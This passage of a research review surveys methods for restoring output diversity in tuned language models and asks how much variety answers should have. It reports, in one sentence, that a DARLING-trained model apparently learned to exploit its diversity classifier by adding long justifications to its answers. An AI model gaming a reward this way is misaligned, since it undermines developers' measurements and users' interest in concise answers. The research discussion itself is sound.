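Their explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. If asked for one joke about coffee, it gives a stock joke, but if asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives a typical distribution, which contains many jokes. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a distribution over US states, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten runs, came close to the states' frequencies in a public pretraining corpus. Direct requests for a state kept returning California and Texas.

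The tests covered ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In creative writing, the method raised mean embedding distance to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
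| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced more than 90% of the gain, while for poems and stories most of the gain came from the probabilities.

The effect on quality was mixed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that the basic version lowered the scores given by an AI judge, though less in larger models, yet they describe the method as harmless to quality. Versions in which the model reasoned first, or continued the list over several turns, raised the scores of larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, nearly all answers remained correct.

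The added variety can also improve synthetic training data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics questions each and fine-tuned small models on them. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with questions from direct prompting and rose to 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling.

In an experiment with Tülu 3 70B, an open model with published checkpoints, a verbalized sampling prompt recovered more than half of the variety the model had lost on poems. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. After DPO, direct prompting scored 10.8% and verbalized sampling about 30%. The remaining variety may be gone, a better prompt might recover it, or it may consist of incoherent poems not worth recovering. Springer and colleagues found a similar limit in official Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 chat models.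 Asking for several different stories in one conversation raised variety, but never to the level of the base models.

Responses within a verbalized sampling list differ by design, so a high average distance between responses doesn't show that the list changes from one call to the next. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 30 responses per creative prompt, in six calls of five. If all six calls had returned the same five jokes, 360 of the 435 possible pairs would still have consisted of two different jokes. Lists can repeat items across calls, as GPT-5.4's many word lists containing "quasar" showed. If a service gave each user one item from the same list of five, a thousand users would see only five different answers.

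### String Seed of Thought

String Seed of Thought aims for variety across calls that each produce a single answer. Misaki and Akiba instruct the model to write a random string and then derive its choice from that string, leaving the model to decide how to derive it.

Suppose the model has to choose between rock, paper and scissors, and writes the string "k7Qz". A common strategy is to add up the characters' numerical codes, here 107 + 55 + 81 + 122 = 365, and divide the sum by the number of options. The remainder is 2, which selects the third option, scissors, because remainders start at 0. For a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, the model can divide the sum by ten and call heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Here the remainder is 5, so the result is tails.

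The string doesn't have to be very random. Let M be the number of options and d_i the total variation distance between the remainder that the i-th character leaves and a perfectly even spread. If M is prime and the characters are independent, the distance of the final choice from an even spread is at most

(√(M − 1)/2) · (2d₁) · (2d₂) · … · (2dₙ)

With three options and a distance of 0.25 for every character, the bound is 0.35 for one character and 0.0007 for ten. The characters a language model writes are not independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for correlated characters if the model uses a suitable hash function. A hash function is a more elaborate way of turning a string into a number.

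They tested five models on choices with stated probabilities. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o called tails every time for a coin that should land tails 70% of the time. The random string reduced its error, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, by 92% on this task and by 88% on a task with nine options. DeepSeek-R1 did as well on the biased coin as a computer's random number generator.

This appears to conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding that telling GPT-4o to follow a sampling algorithm hardly helped, reducing the average distance only from 0.52 to 0.48. They attribute this to the random number the algorithm uses, because GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a whole number from 1 to 100. A string probably works better because it combines many small choices, so a strong preference in choosing one character matters less.

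For open-ended requests, the model has to supply its own options. DeepSeek-R1 usually listed some candidates and used the string to pick one, which amounts to verbalized sampling with a better method for the final choice. For creative prompts, it more often wrote a template and used parts of the string to fill in details. On NoveltyBench's WildChat prompts, the baseline was a plain request for a diverse answer at a temperature of 0.6, which is easy to beat. Using the string raised the number of distinct answers among eight from 3.39 to 5.25, and utility from 4.08 to 4.86. On the curated prompts, where Misaki and Akiba also tried a temperature of 1, the string gave more distinct answers but slightly lower utility overall. In the creative category it did better on both scores, with 5.90 distinct answers against 5.25 and utility of 6.44 against 6.20.

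A developer could put this instruction in a system prompt to vary the answers given to users who each ask once. The method requires generating extra text, and models below about 8 billion parameters often can't do the arithmetic. Some models also take shortcuts, such as using only the first character, which brings back the original bias.

### Why raising the temperature recovers little

Temperature acts on the gap between the model's scores for possible next tokens. If the favourite leads an alternative by g, measured in natural logarithms, the alternative is exp(−g/T) times as likely at temperature T. Jang and colleagues found gaps from 3.75 to more than 16 in GPT-4o. With a gap of 14, the alternative comes up about once for every 1.2 million appearances of the favourite at T = 1, and once for every 1,100 at T = 2, the highest setting that OpenAI's interface allows. A 70:30 split would need

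T = 14 / ln(0.7/0.3) = 16.5

At that temperature, nonsensical tokens would crowd out both sensible options.

Raising the temperature can add more variety when the logit gap between the favourite and the alternative is smaller. With a gap of 3.75, the alternative is 2% as likely as the favourite at T = 1 and 15% as likely at T = 2. This may be why DeepSeek-R1 gave almost one more distinct answer out of eight on NoveltyBench when Misaki and Akiba raised its temperature from 0.6 to 1.

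Raising the temperature is also riskier in long responses, because it affects every token, even though the choice between a Toyota and a Mazda happens at only one or two. If a higher temperature gives each token a 0.5% chance of being bad, a 300-token response has a 78% chance of containing at least one bad token. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that raising the temperature to vary Llama 3.1 8B's invented characters sharply reduced quality. Springer and colleagues found that beyond a certain temperature, stories by ordinary fine-tuned models got worse without becoming more varied.

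Randomly varying the prompt diversified the survey answers much more than raising the temperature did. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and varied the question's wording and the persona's placement, the entropy of GPT-4o's repeated answers rose by 0.42 nats, compared with 0.07 nats from a temperature of 1.5. The shuffling also cut the error of the pooled answers from 0.46 to 0.36. Adjusting the temperature can still help, since Zhang, Yu and colleagues got a better balance of diversity and quality by combining it with verbalized sampling.

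### Letting a base model make some of the choices

A decoding method could avoid temperature's main fault by adding variety only at tokens where several continuations make sense. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, do this with BACo, which runs a base model and its chat version side by side. A simple rule, called the router, determines which model writes each word.

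Their best router uses the chat model's preferred token if it is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model chooses the token if its most likely option has a probability below a threshold γ, and the chat model chooses if not. When a filly's name is due, a base model will probably spread its probability over many names, so the router lets it choose the name. The chat model then writes most of the explanation. Raising γ lets the base model choose more tokens, which increases variety.

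In a preliminary test on WildChat prompts, the Llama 3 8B base model gave more varied answers than the chat version, but much worse ones. The base model gave 8.13 distinct answers out of ten, with an average quality of 1.28 on NoveltyBench's scale, while the chat version gave 2.58, with a quality of 7.62. Wang and colleagues compared methods over a range of settings by plotting diversity against quality and measuring the area under each method's curve. On NoveltyBench prompts, averaged over many pairs of measures, the area was 0.474 for BACo, 0.200 for the chat model at different temperatures, and 0.142 for the base model.

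Choosing between the models at random came surprisingly close, at 0.451. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to variety in wording, and the random router contributed less to the best combinations of semantic diversity and quality. Still, much of the benefit seems to come simply from mixing the models.

Four expert annotators preferred BACo's sets of answers for diversity in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench prompts and 64% on WildChat prompts. They also rated BACo's quality higher than the chat model's on a five-point scale, by 4.04 to 2.83 on NoveltyBench and 3.83 to 3.44 on WildChat. The automatic quality scores were almost equal, at 5.85 for BACo and 5.93 for the chat model. The chat model's score is well below the 7.62 from the preliminary test, so the model may have been run at a raised temperature, which would have made it a weaker baseline.

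When Wang and colleagues replaced BACo's base model with a second chat model, the area shrank to 0.014, so the variety must come from the base model. BACo therefore doesn't show that the chat model still had the missing answers. But the chat model could evidently continue well from choices it would rarely have made itself, so at least some of what tuning removes is the tendency to start an unusual answer, while the ability to write about unusual things remains.

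The method requires access to a base model, which most commercial developers don't provide, and enough computing power to run two models. At high values of γ, responses tend to end too early. Because a base model has had no safety training, Wang and colleagues recommend adding content filters.

### Training on answers that are rare and good

Further training can make varied answers the default, so that users don't need a special prompt. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) does this by keeping DPO's loss function and changing only which responses go into the preference pairs. Ordinary DPO on a model's own outputs takes the response with the highest reward as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. DivPO instead takes the rarest response from a group near the top of the reward range as the winner, and the most common response from a group near the bottom as the loser.

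Suppose a model suggests Silver Mist six times (reward 8), Oolong once (7.8), Horse four times (3) and Xq once (2.5). DPO would train it to prefer Silver Mist, the highest-reward answer, to Xq, the lowest. This reinforces an answer the model already gives often and discourages one it rarely gives. DivPO trains the model to prefer the rarest answer in a high-reward group to the most common answer in a low-reward group. If each group covers a tenth of the reward range, the model learns to prefer Oolong to Horse. Widening the high-reward group allows the preferred answer to be rarer, but also worse.

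Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In one task, the model invented people with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. Over 10,000 attempts, the share of unique values averaged 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, when both methods generated new pairs during training. Quality hardly changed, with reward scores of 0.141, 0.139 and 0.141. In another task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 75% more diverse than DPO's, with a 6% lower reward. The differences were smaller when the original Llama model turned the lists into full stories. Stories based on DivPO's lists had 15% more unique words and a 2% lower reward. The diversity figures measure vocabulary, so they don't show how far the plots differed.

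DARLING includes diversity in the reward. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses. The reward for a response is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other responses judged different from it by a classifier that reads longer text, which Li and colleagues built for this method. The training algorithm then raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards.

If three of four responses are Silver Mist, with a quality of 8, and the fourth is Oolong, with a quality of 6, training on quality alone would favour Silver Mist because its quality is above the average of 7.5. With the multiplication, each Silver Mist gets a reward of 8 · 1/3 = 2.7 and Oolong gets 6, so Oolong gains probability. However, a name with a quality of 3 in Oolong's place would also gain probability, because its reward would still be above 2.7. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes a method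 called MODA that guards against this by rewarding diversity only if a response exceeds a quality threshold set for each prompt.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 WildChat prompts, comparing DARLING with GRPO trained with a reward for quality alone. AlpacaEval gives the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons a model wins against a fixed reference model, and EQ-Bench rates creative writing. The last column shows NoveltyBench's distinct score.

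| Model | AlpacaEval | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 31.9 | 636 | 5.28 |
| with GRPO | 48.7 | 659 | 2.08 |
| with DivPO | 43.5 | 639 | 4.34 |
| with DARLING | 55.2 | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, as released | 44.6 | 737 | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3 | 1261 | 2.31 |
| with DARLING | 80.4 | 1531 | 4.26 |

DARLING did better than GRPO on both quality and variety at each size. For the 8B model, it mainly prevented a loss of variety, since 5.49 is barely above the starting point. DivPO kept more variety than GRPO but gained less quality. GRPO caused a collapse here but barely reduced variety in Qwen3 1.7B in GX-Chen and colleagues' run on WildChat prompts, so methods that prevent collapse need to be tested where ordinary training causes it.

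The distinct scores are weaker evidence for DARLING than for the other methods, because its classifier was trained on NoveltyBench's own labels. One of Li and colleagues' examples suggests that the model may have learned to exploit the classifier by explaining more, which gives it more differences to find. A user asks for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from and doesn't want to hear the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model names three different shops in four answers but adds a long justification to each.

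The quality results don't have this problem. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality, and the reward model used in training was Athene-RM-8B, not the Skywork model that NoveltyBench uses to calculate utility. Ismayilzada and colleagues' creative preference optimisation, however, did train on the Skywork model. DivPO's own experiments used ArmoRM as the reward model and didn't involve NoveltyBench. Verbalized sampling, String Seed of Thought and BACo involve no training, so they can't have learned the classifier's mistakes.

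### Raising the reward of improbable answers

MARA, short for Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, starts from the formula for the optimum of preference tuning, in which a good but improbable response stays improbable. GX-Chen and colleagues work out how much extra reward would cancel the disadvantage. They choose a threshold τ for a good response and an anchor z, the good response that the reference model gives most often. Responses below the threshold keep their reward. Every response y at or above it gets

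R̄(y) = R(z) + β · [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

The rarer a good response is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β)

The right-hand side no longer depends on y, so all good responses have the same probability at the optimum. If a reference model gives two correct answers 45% and 3% of the time, ordinary training keeps that 15 to 1 ratio. With β = 0.01, a bonus of 0.01 · ln 15, or 0.027, for the rarer answer makes the two equally likely.

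GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity over ordinary KL-regularised training without lowering quality. They tested it on language models, using tasks with and without automatically checkable answers, and on a model that designs molecules. In their run with Qwen3 1.7B, however, there was little collapse for MARA to prevent.

The formula equalises the probabilities of individual responses, not of equivalence classes, so an answer with ten acceptable phrasings would be ten times as likely as an answer with one. Long responses would also take most of the probability from short ones if training reached the optimum, because there are far more of them. The threshold has to be strict too, because any strange response that passes it receives a large bonus.

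When a program can count outcomes, inverse probability scaling avoids the first of these problems because it treats all wordings of an outcome alike. Sinha and colleagues add that a KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only determines how close the model stays to the reference model.

### Keeping the choice of content out of fine-tuning

DivPO, DARLING and MARA change preference tuning or reinforcement learning, but much of the variety can disappear earlier, during SFT. The annotation method of Springer and colleagues addresses this earlier loss. The model learns from its pretraining text, rather than from the SFT examples, which tags to write, such as a topic or a location. When the trained model receives a prompt, it first writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them.

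Springer and colleagues used the annotation method to train models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters, and compared them with models that had the same amount of pretraining and ordinary SFT. They measured story variety as the average entropy of eight features, including the main character's name, the setting and the genre. At the largest size, the base model scored 8.56, ordinary SFT 6.88 and the annotation method 8.30. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.4% for ordinary SFT and 62.3% for the annotation method. At equal judged story quality, the annotated models were also more varied. The annotated models were trained without NoveltyBench's classifier or reward model, and Springer and colleagues used embeddings to measure diversity on the benchmark's prompts.

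They also varied the fine-tuning data, using sets of about 200,000 short stories on 5, 14 or 48 topics. The variety of the model's stories increased with the number of topics under ordinary SFT, but depended much less on it when the data had annotations.

The method is hard to adopt because it can't repair an existing model. When Springer and colleagues used annotations only in SFT, diversity stayed well below that of the full method. Their models are also tiny by current standards and often write barely coherent stories, so the result still needs to be tested on models large enough to be useful.

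One of their control experiments bears on whether tuning erases answers. They had the finished 2.5-billion-parameter model write stories without first writing tags. Its diversity score fell from 8.30 to 7.01, close to the 6.88 of ordinary SFT, even though its weights were the same.

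## How much variety answers should have

A developer who knows how to restore variety still has to decide how much to restore. NoveltyBench rewards every additional good answer, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that every user wants one. They describe two standards and leave the choice open. A model's answers could cover what many different people would say, or the model could answer like a single adviser whose views stay the same whoever asks. They judge that current models meet neither standard, because the models cover only part of the human range and aren't fully consistent across similar prompts. Zhang and colleagues hope for models that can adjust to the task and to what the user expects.

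### A population or one adviser

The eight people who answered the car question for NoveltyBench named a Subaru BRZ, a Honda Civic, a Toyota Camry, a Rivian, a Prius, a Mazda CX-5, a Tesla Model Y and a Volvo XC90. The BRZ is a small sports car and the XC90 seats seven, so the best choice depends on the buyer. GPT-4o is given no information about the person asking, yet it recommends the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. The best argument for making a model's answers vary as people's do is that no car suits everyone, and a widely used language model that always recommends one car could steer a whole market towards it.

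When each user asks only once, always recommending the option that suits the most people works better than varying the recommendation. Suppose car A would suit 40% of the people who ask, and cars B and C would suit 30% each. A model that always recommends A gives 40% of users the right car. A model that recommends each car in proportion to the share of people it suits is right only 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), because it chooses without regard to the particular user. Random variety helps only when people ask again. After two answers, the varied model has named the right car for 56% of users, while the consistent model remains at 40%. A model that names all three cars and explains whom each one suits does better than either, and it can give the same reply every time.

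For a die roll, the two standards require nearly the same variety. One person who rolls a die ten times gets different numbers, so even the most consistent adviser's answers would vary. The answers should match the rolls of a fair die rather than the rolls people imagine, since NoveltyBench's eight writers chose mostly high numbers. A fixed answer is useful only to a programmer who needs the same rolls again to repeat a simulation exactly.

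The case for consistent answers is strongest for medical questions. If someone asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, the model should give everyone the same correct figure, whereas a model that reproduced the range of answers people give would repeat their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues mention healthcare and legal help as areas where people rely on consistent answers, but add that consistency can impose a single view on users.

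Giving every patient the same answer is dangerous where doctors disagree, for instance about whether to operate on a slipped disc or wait. If a model always recommends surgery, a patient who returns for a second opinion gets the first one again, and any error in the model's judgement affects every patient. But recommending surgery to some patients and waiting to others at random would be hard to defend. A good doctor would explain both options and what the decision depends on.

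### Three kinds of pluralism

In these examples, variety can appear within one answer, between answers to users with different needs, or between repeated answers to the same prompt. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names and defines each of these. The paper is mainly about values and opinions, but its definitions also apply to cars.

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping the answers by meaning, and dropping those with too little support. If the cut-off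 is too low, the model presents a fringe view as the equal of a well-supported one, which is known as false balance. Stating how much support each view has would help, although models in 2024 did this poorly.

Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a perspective someone specifies, such as a school of philosophy or a set of values. Such a model could recommend one car to a buyer who cares most about emissions and another to a buyer who cares most about price. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow, and broad ones, such as a nationality, can lead to stereotyped answers.

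Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as some reference population would:

p(y | x) = share of the population that would answer x with y

A researcher using a model to try out a survey needs it to give each answer as often as people do. This is harder to justify for a general assistant. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose answers a model such as ChatGPT should reproduce, and point out that for many open-ended requests nobody has data on how often people give each answer. A model that matched people's answers faithfully would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

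NoveltyBench's main scores measure only the variety between repeated answers, without comparing it to a reference population. If a model replied to the car question ten times with the same well-argued list of five cars, its distinct_10 would be 1, the same as if it had named only the RAV4 each time, even though the user would have seen five cars in the first reply. Because the prompt stays fixed, the scores also can't show whether the model would adapt to a user who said more.

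Sorensen and colleagues thought RLHF might encourage Overton pluralism indirectly, if people prefer answers that cover several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes Overton pluralism an explicit aim of training. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three definitions say too little about how societies organise and contest values. It draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to treat a distribution of opinions as the product of power, position and institutions. On that view, a model that copies the distribution is not neutral, because it also copies the inequalities behind it.

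Many assistants now use stored memories of earlier conversations to shape their answers. Tan and colleagues tested whether this reduces the variety of answers even when the user's taste is a poor guide, as when someone who loves a certain musician asks who should represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without memories, GPT-6-Sol gave an average of 3.67 distinct answers out of ten. With each of five memory systems, it averaged between 2.16 and 2.81. Across six models, the share of questions that got just one distinct answer rose from about 6% without memories to about 34% with them.

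Users as a group don't necessarily see less variety. Their stored memories differ, so a model might give each user a narrower set of answers while the sets differ more from user to user. Tan and colleagues measured only the variety that one user would see.

### Several views in one answer

Preference tuning might reduce the variety between answers but increase the variety within each one. If so, repeated answers would look more alike, but each user would learn just as much. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. They asked the base model and its chat version 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics.

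The chat model's answers shared more words with one another than the base model's did. Their average similarity was 0.36, compared with 0.17, on a scale from 0 (no shared word stems) to 1 (identical sets of stems). The chat model's answers were also eleven times as long, which may explain part of the difference, because longer texts on one topic tend to share more of their common words.

GPT-4 then sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and it took the same stance from one attempt to the next.

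Lake and colleagues also checked whether tuning had removed useful content. They drew five base-model answers to each of 50 open-ended questions, including requests for advice. GPT-4 then rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how fully a chat-model answer covered it. The base-model answers with the most uncovered content tended to be the least helpful. They concluded that the apparent loss of diversity came largely from the chat model dropping poor material and merging the rest into longer answers.

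The result is a good reason not to treat every rise in similarity as a loss. Karouzos and colleagues measured a steep fall in embedding distance on contested topics in Olmo 3, which could have the same cause, since balanced answers lie closer together than one-sided ones. Finding out would require checking the content of the answers, as Lake and colleagues did.

But the explanation applies only where answers can be merged. A model can put two views on nuclear power into one reply, but it can't combine ten plots into one story without making the story worse, and it can't merge several names when someone asks for one. GPT-4o's five car recommendations didn't merge answers either, since each named only the RAV4. Even where merging is possible, a debater may find a committed argument for one side more useful than a balanced summary, and answering "both" doesn't tell readers which side has better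 evidence.

### Calibration to a target population

If a model is supposed to represent a particular population, researchers can measure whether it varies too little or too much. Skobelev and colleagues do this with the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers coincide:

R = C(model) / C(people)

At R = 1, the model is as varied as the people. At R = 2, it offers half as many effective choices, which counts as mode collapse. When R is below 1, the model is more varied than the people, a fault called over-dispersion.

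If people choose the four options in a survey question 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the chance that two random answers match, C, is 0.30. A model that chooses them 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the time has a C of 0.655, so R, the model's C divided by people's, is 2.2. A model that spreads its answers evenly has a C of 0.25 and an R of 0.83. It exaggerates how divided people are, though it would do well on a count of distinct answers.

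R compares only how concentrated the answers are. A model that reversed the shares, giving the least popular option 40%, would also score exactly 1 while badly misrepresenting the population. Distributional pluralism therefore requires both an R of 1 and a model whose most common answers are also the most common in the population.

Skobelev and colleagues applied the ratio to three large opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies, and the multinational World Values Survey. They described a demographic group to the model, asked a survey question, and measured the probability the model assigned to each option. The human figure was the share of pairs of respondents in that group who gave the same answer.

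They tested four small chat models. For three of them (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5-4B), the median ratio was between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey, so these models had between a third and two thirds of the human variety. All three did worst on the World Values Survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started with a ratio close to 1.

The results for computer code were more mixed. The same four models each wrote 32 programs per problem for a large set of programming problems. Exact matches between whole programs are too rare to count, so Skobelev and colleagues measured structural similarity instead of collisions and compared the models' programs with people's accepted solutions. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Programs from both Gemma models varied less than people's, while those from both Qwen models varied more.

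Part of that extra variety may be worthless, because some of Qwen's unusual structures may belong to wrong solutions. The models' programs only had to be valid Python, whereas the human programs had all been accepted.

To explain why a tuned model can err in either direction, Skobelev and colleagues split the gap into three parts. Let p_a be the share of people who give answer a, and b_a the average error in the model's probability for that answer over many training runs. Then

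average C(model) − C(people) = V + Σ b_a² + 2 · Σ p_a · b_a

V is the variance in each answer's probability between training runs, summed over all answers. V and the squared errors are never negative, so they can only add to collapse. The last term is negative when the model gives popular answers too little probability. For the model that spreads its answers evenly over four options, V is 0, the squared errors sum to 0.05 and the last term is −0.10. The total is −0.05, which equals 0.25 − 0.30.

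They also prove that this gap can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence of the model from the population:

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

A model that learns the population's answers well enough must therefore have about the right amount of variety. In the surveys, fine-tuning on about 3,000 or more human answers brought every model's median ratio to within 10% of 1. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move the ratio away from 1. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started near 1 and rose to 2.22 on the General Social Survey before it recovered.

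The method works where someone has recorded what the target population says. Survey organisations have done this for political opinions. NoveltyBench has eight recorded answers for names of fillies, but no one has recorded answers to most of the requests people make of a chat model.

### The right kind of variety for the task

Even with a target population, someone has to decide which differences between answers matter. Jain and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on the task. They distinguish eight kinds of task and say what should vary in each:

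| Kind of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die. | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Practical problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy. | The approach |
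| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Creative elements, such as theme or genre |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view |

A model asked how many divisors 196 has should always answer nine, but it might list them one time and work from the prime factors the next. A general instruction to be diverse doesn't require the answer to stay the same. Jain and colleagues warn that on a history question, such an instruction could lead a model to misrepresent events for the sake of variety.

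One sampling method has the model classify the prompt first and then adds an instruction for that kind of task. For a mathematics problem, the instruction asks for a different strategy and states that there is only one correct answer. Its developers report that this increased variety in the kinds of task where they wanted it and kept answers consistent in the others.

People seem to draw similar distinctions without being given definitions. The 11 people whose verdicts were used to test NoveltyBench's classifier judged pairs of answers by their own sense of a meaningful difference. Another 11 judged the same pairs using the definitions for each kind of task, and the two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90.

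The table clearly separates the two medical questions, since a maximum dose has one correct answer and the decision about surgery calls for advice. It is less helpful for the car question. Jain and colleagues class opinions as something that should vary, which favours the population over the adviser, but the classification doesn't settle whether the different views belong in separate answers or together in one. It also doesn't specify how often each view should appear.

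### When many people get the same answers

However much variety suits one user, repetition across millions of users could have effects that none of them would notice. Skobelev and colleagues summarise some early evidence from 2024 experiments on people who wrote with a model's help. Doshi and Hauser found that AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Padmakumar and He found less varied content in essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. In a study by Anderson and colleagues, ChatGPT users had more ideas, and more detailed ones, than users of another creativity tool, but the ideas differed less from person to person.

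Each writer can benefit from using a model while the group's writing becomes more uniform. The effect could be larger or smaller today, because the models in these experiments are several generations old and people have had time to learn how to use language models.

One remedy would be for people to use different models, but the similarity between models' answers (the "artificial hivemind") would limit its effect. Jiang and colleagues also report a count of shared answers that doesn't depend on a similarity threshold. For each question, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, took the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if each model gave its own distinct set of answers and, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate, about 22 if it made no difference which model an answer came from.

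A count of eight is closer to what separate models would produce than to what interchangeable ones would. It still shows real overlap, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each answered the question 50 times. There is also no human comparison for the most striking example, the many models that compare time to a river. The image goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and people might choose it nearly as often. In both cases, the C(people) term of the collision ratio is missing. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from online workers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

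In a later revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison with unrelated prompts as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. They also soften their conclusion about remedies, presenting changes to training as one part of a solution alongside better sampling and prompting.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 responses to open-ended questions, and 25 people compare the responses in each of 500 pairs. The annotators often disagreed about which response was better. The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The scores matched the human ratings less well when the responses were of similar quality or when annotators disagreed strongly.

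Preference tuning amplifies small differences in reward, so if a reward model mistakenly scores some answers slightly too low, the tuned model could stop giving them even though people like them just as much. When many developers use similar reward models, the same answers could disappear from all their models.

The drop in correlation exaggerates the problem, though. When responses differ little in quality, chance accounts for more of the difference between their average ratings, each based on 25 ratings, so even a very good reward model would show a lower correlation. A more direct test would measure how far apart the reward model scores answers that people rate equally.

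### Chat models compared with web search

For factual questions, models can be compared with the web pages that people would otherwise read, rather than with human writers. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *What and Whose Knowledge?* for 27 models and 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, then used a language model to break the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million separate claims.

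Wright and colleagues then grouped claims that entail each other and computed an effective number of claims for each topic by applying the Vendi score's formula to the groups' shares of the claims. They reduced the samples to a comparable level of completeness before comparing them, because larger samples contain more rare claims.

Every model had less variety than the first 40 results of a Google search. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while the search results averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's statement about the study, describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the difference relative to Google is 15.7%. The true gap is probably larger, because 40 pages are a small sample of the web.

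Between late 2022 and 2025, answers became more varied with newer releases in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains over their predecessors. This counts against the idea that models are steadily becoming less varied.

The finding by Wright and colleagues also seems to contradict NoveltyBench, where Gemma 3 27B has a much lower utility than Gemma 2 27B. But they measure variety differently, by varying the prompt and counting every claim in long replies. A model could recommend the same car every time and still mention more facts about cars than its predecessor. Newer models may also write in more detail, which would produce more distinct claims.

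A higher count also doesn't mean that each user is better informed. The count pools replies to 200 prompts, while most people ask once and read one reply. It also includes false and trivial claims, which are common on the web, with the same weight as important ones.

Some of the other results agree with NoveltyBench's. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Giving a model extracts from web pages before it answered raised its variety by about 70% on average. This advantage could shrink if models write more of the web.

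The benefit varied across the 12 countries and was greatest for those whose topics had varied search results, including the United States, where Wright and colleagues ran the searches. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of these countries, and did not reflect the local articles more for any of them. All the prompts were in English, so the result may not hold for prompts in other languages. But a person who asks in English about another country's history will tend to get the version written by English speakers, even from a model whose claims vary widely.

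## Whether helpfulness and diversity are in tension

More variety would cost nothing if it left the quality of each answer unchanged. The argument that developers must give up some of one to get the other has four premises:

1. Preference tuning improves the single answer a user gets.
2. It makes repeated answers to the same prompt less varied.
3. Some of the lost variety was worth having.
4. No available training method brings the improvement without the loss.

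A gain in helpfulness that coincides with a loss of diversity doesn't by itself show a trade-off between them. If the lost answers were all bad, losing them did no harm. If some were good, developers can still avoid the harm by using a training method that keeps those answers, if one exists.

### Better single answers

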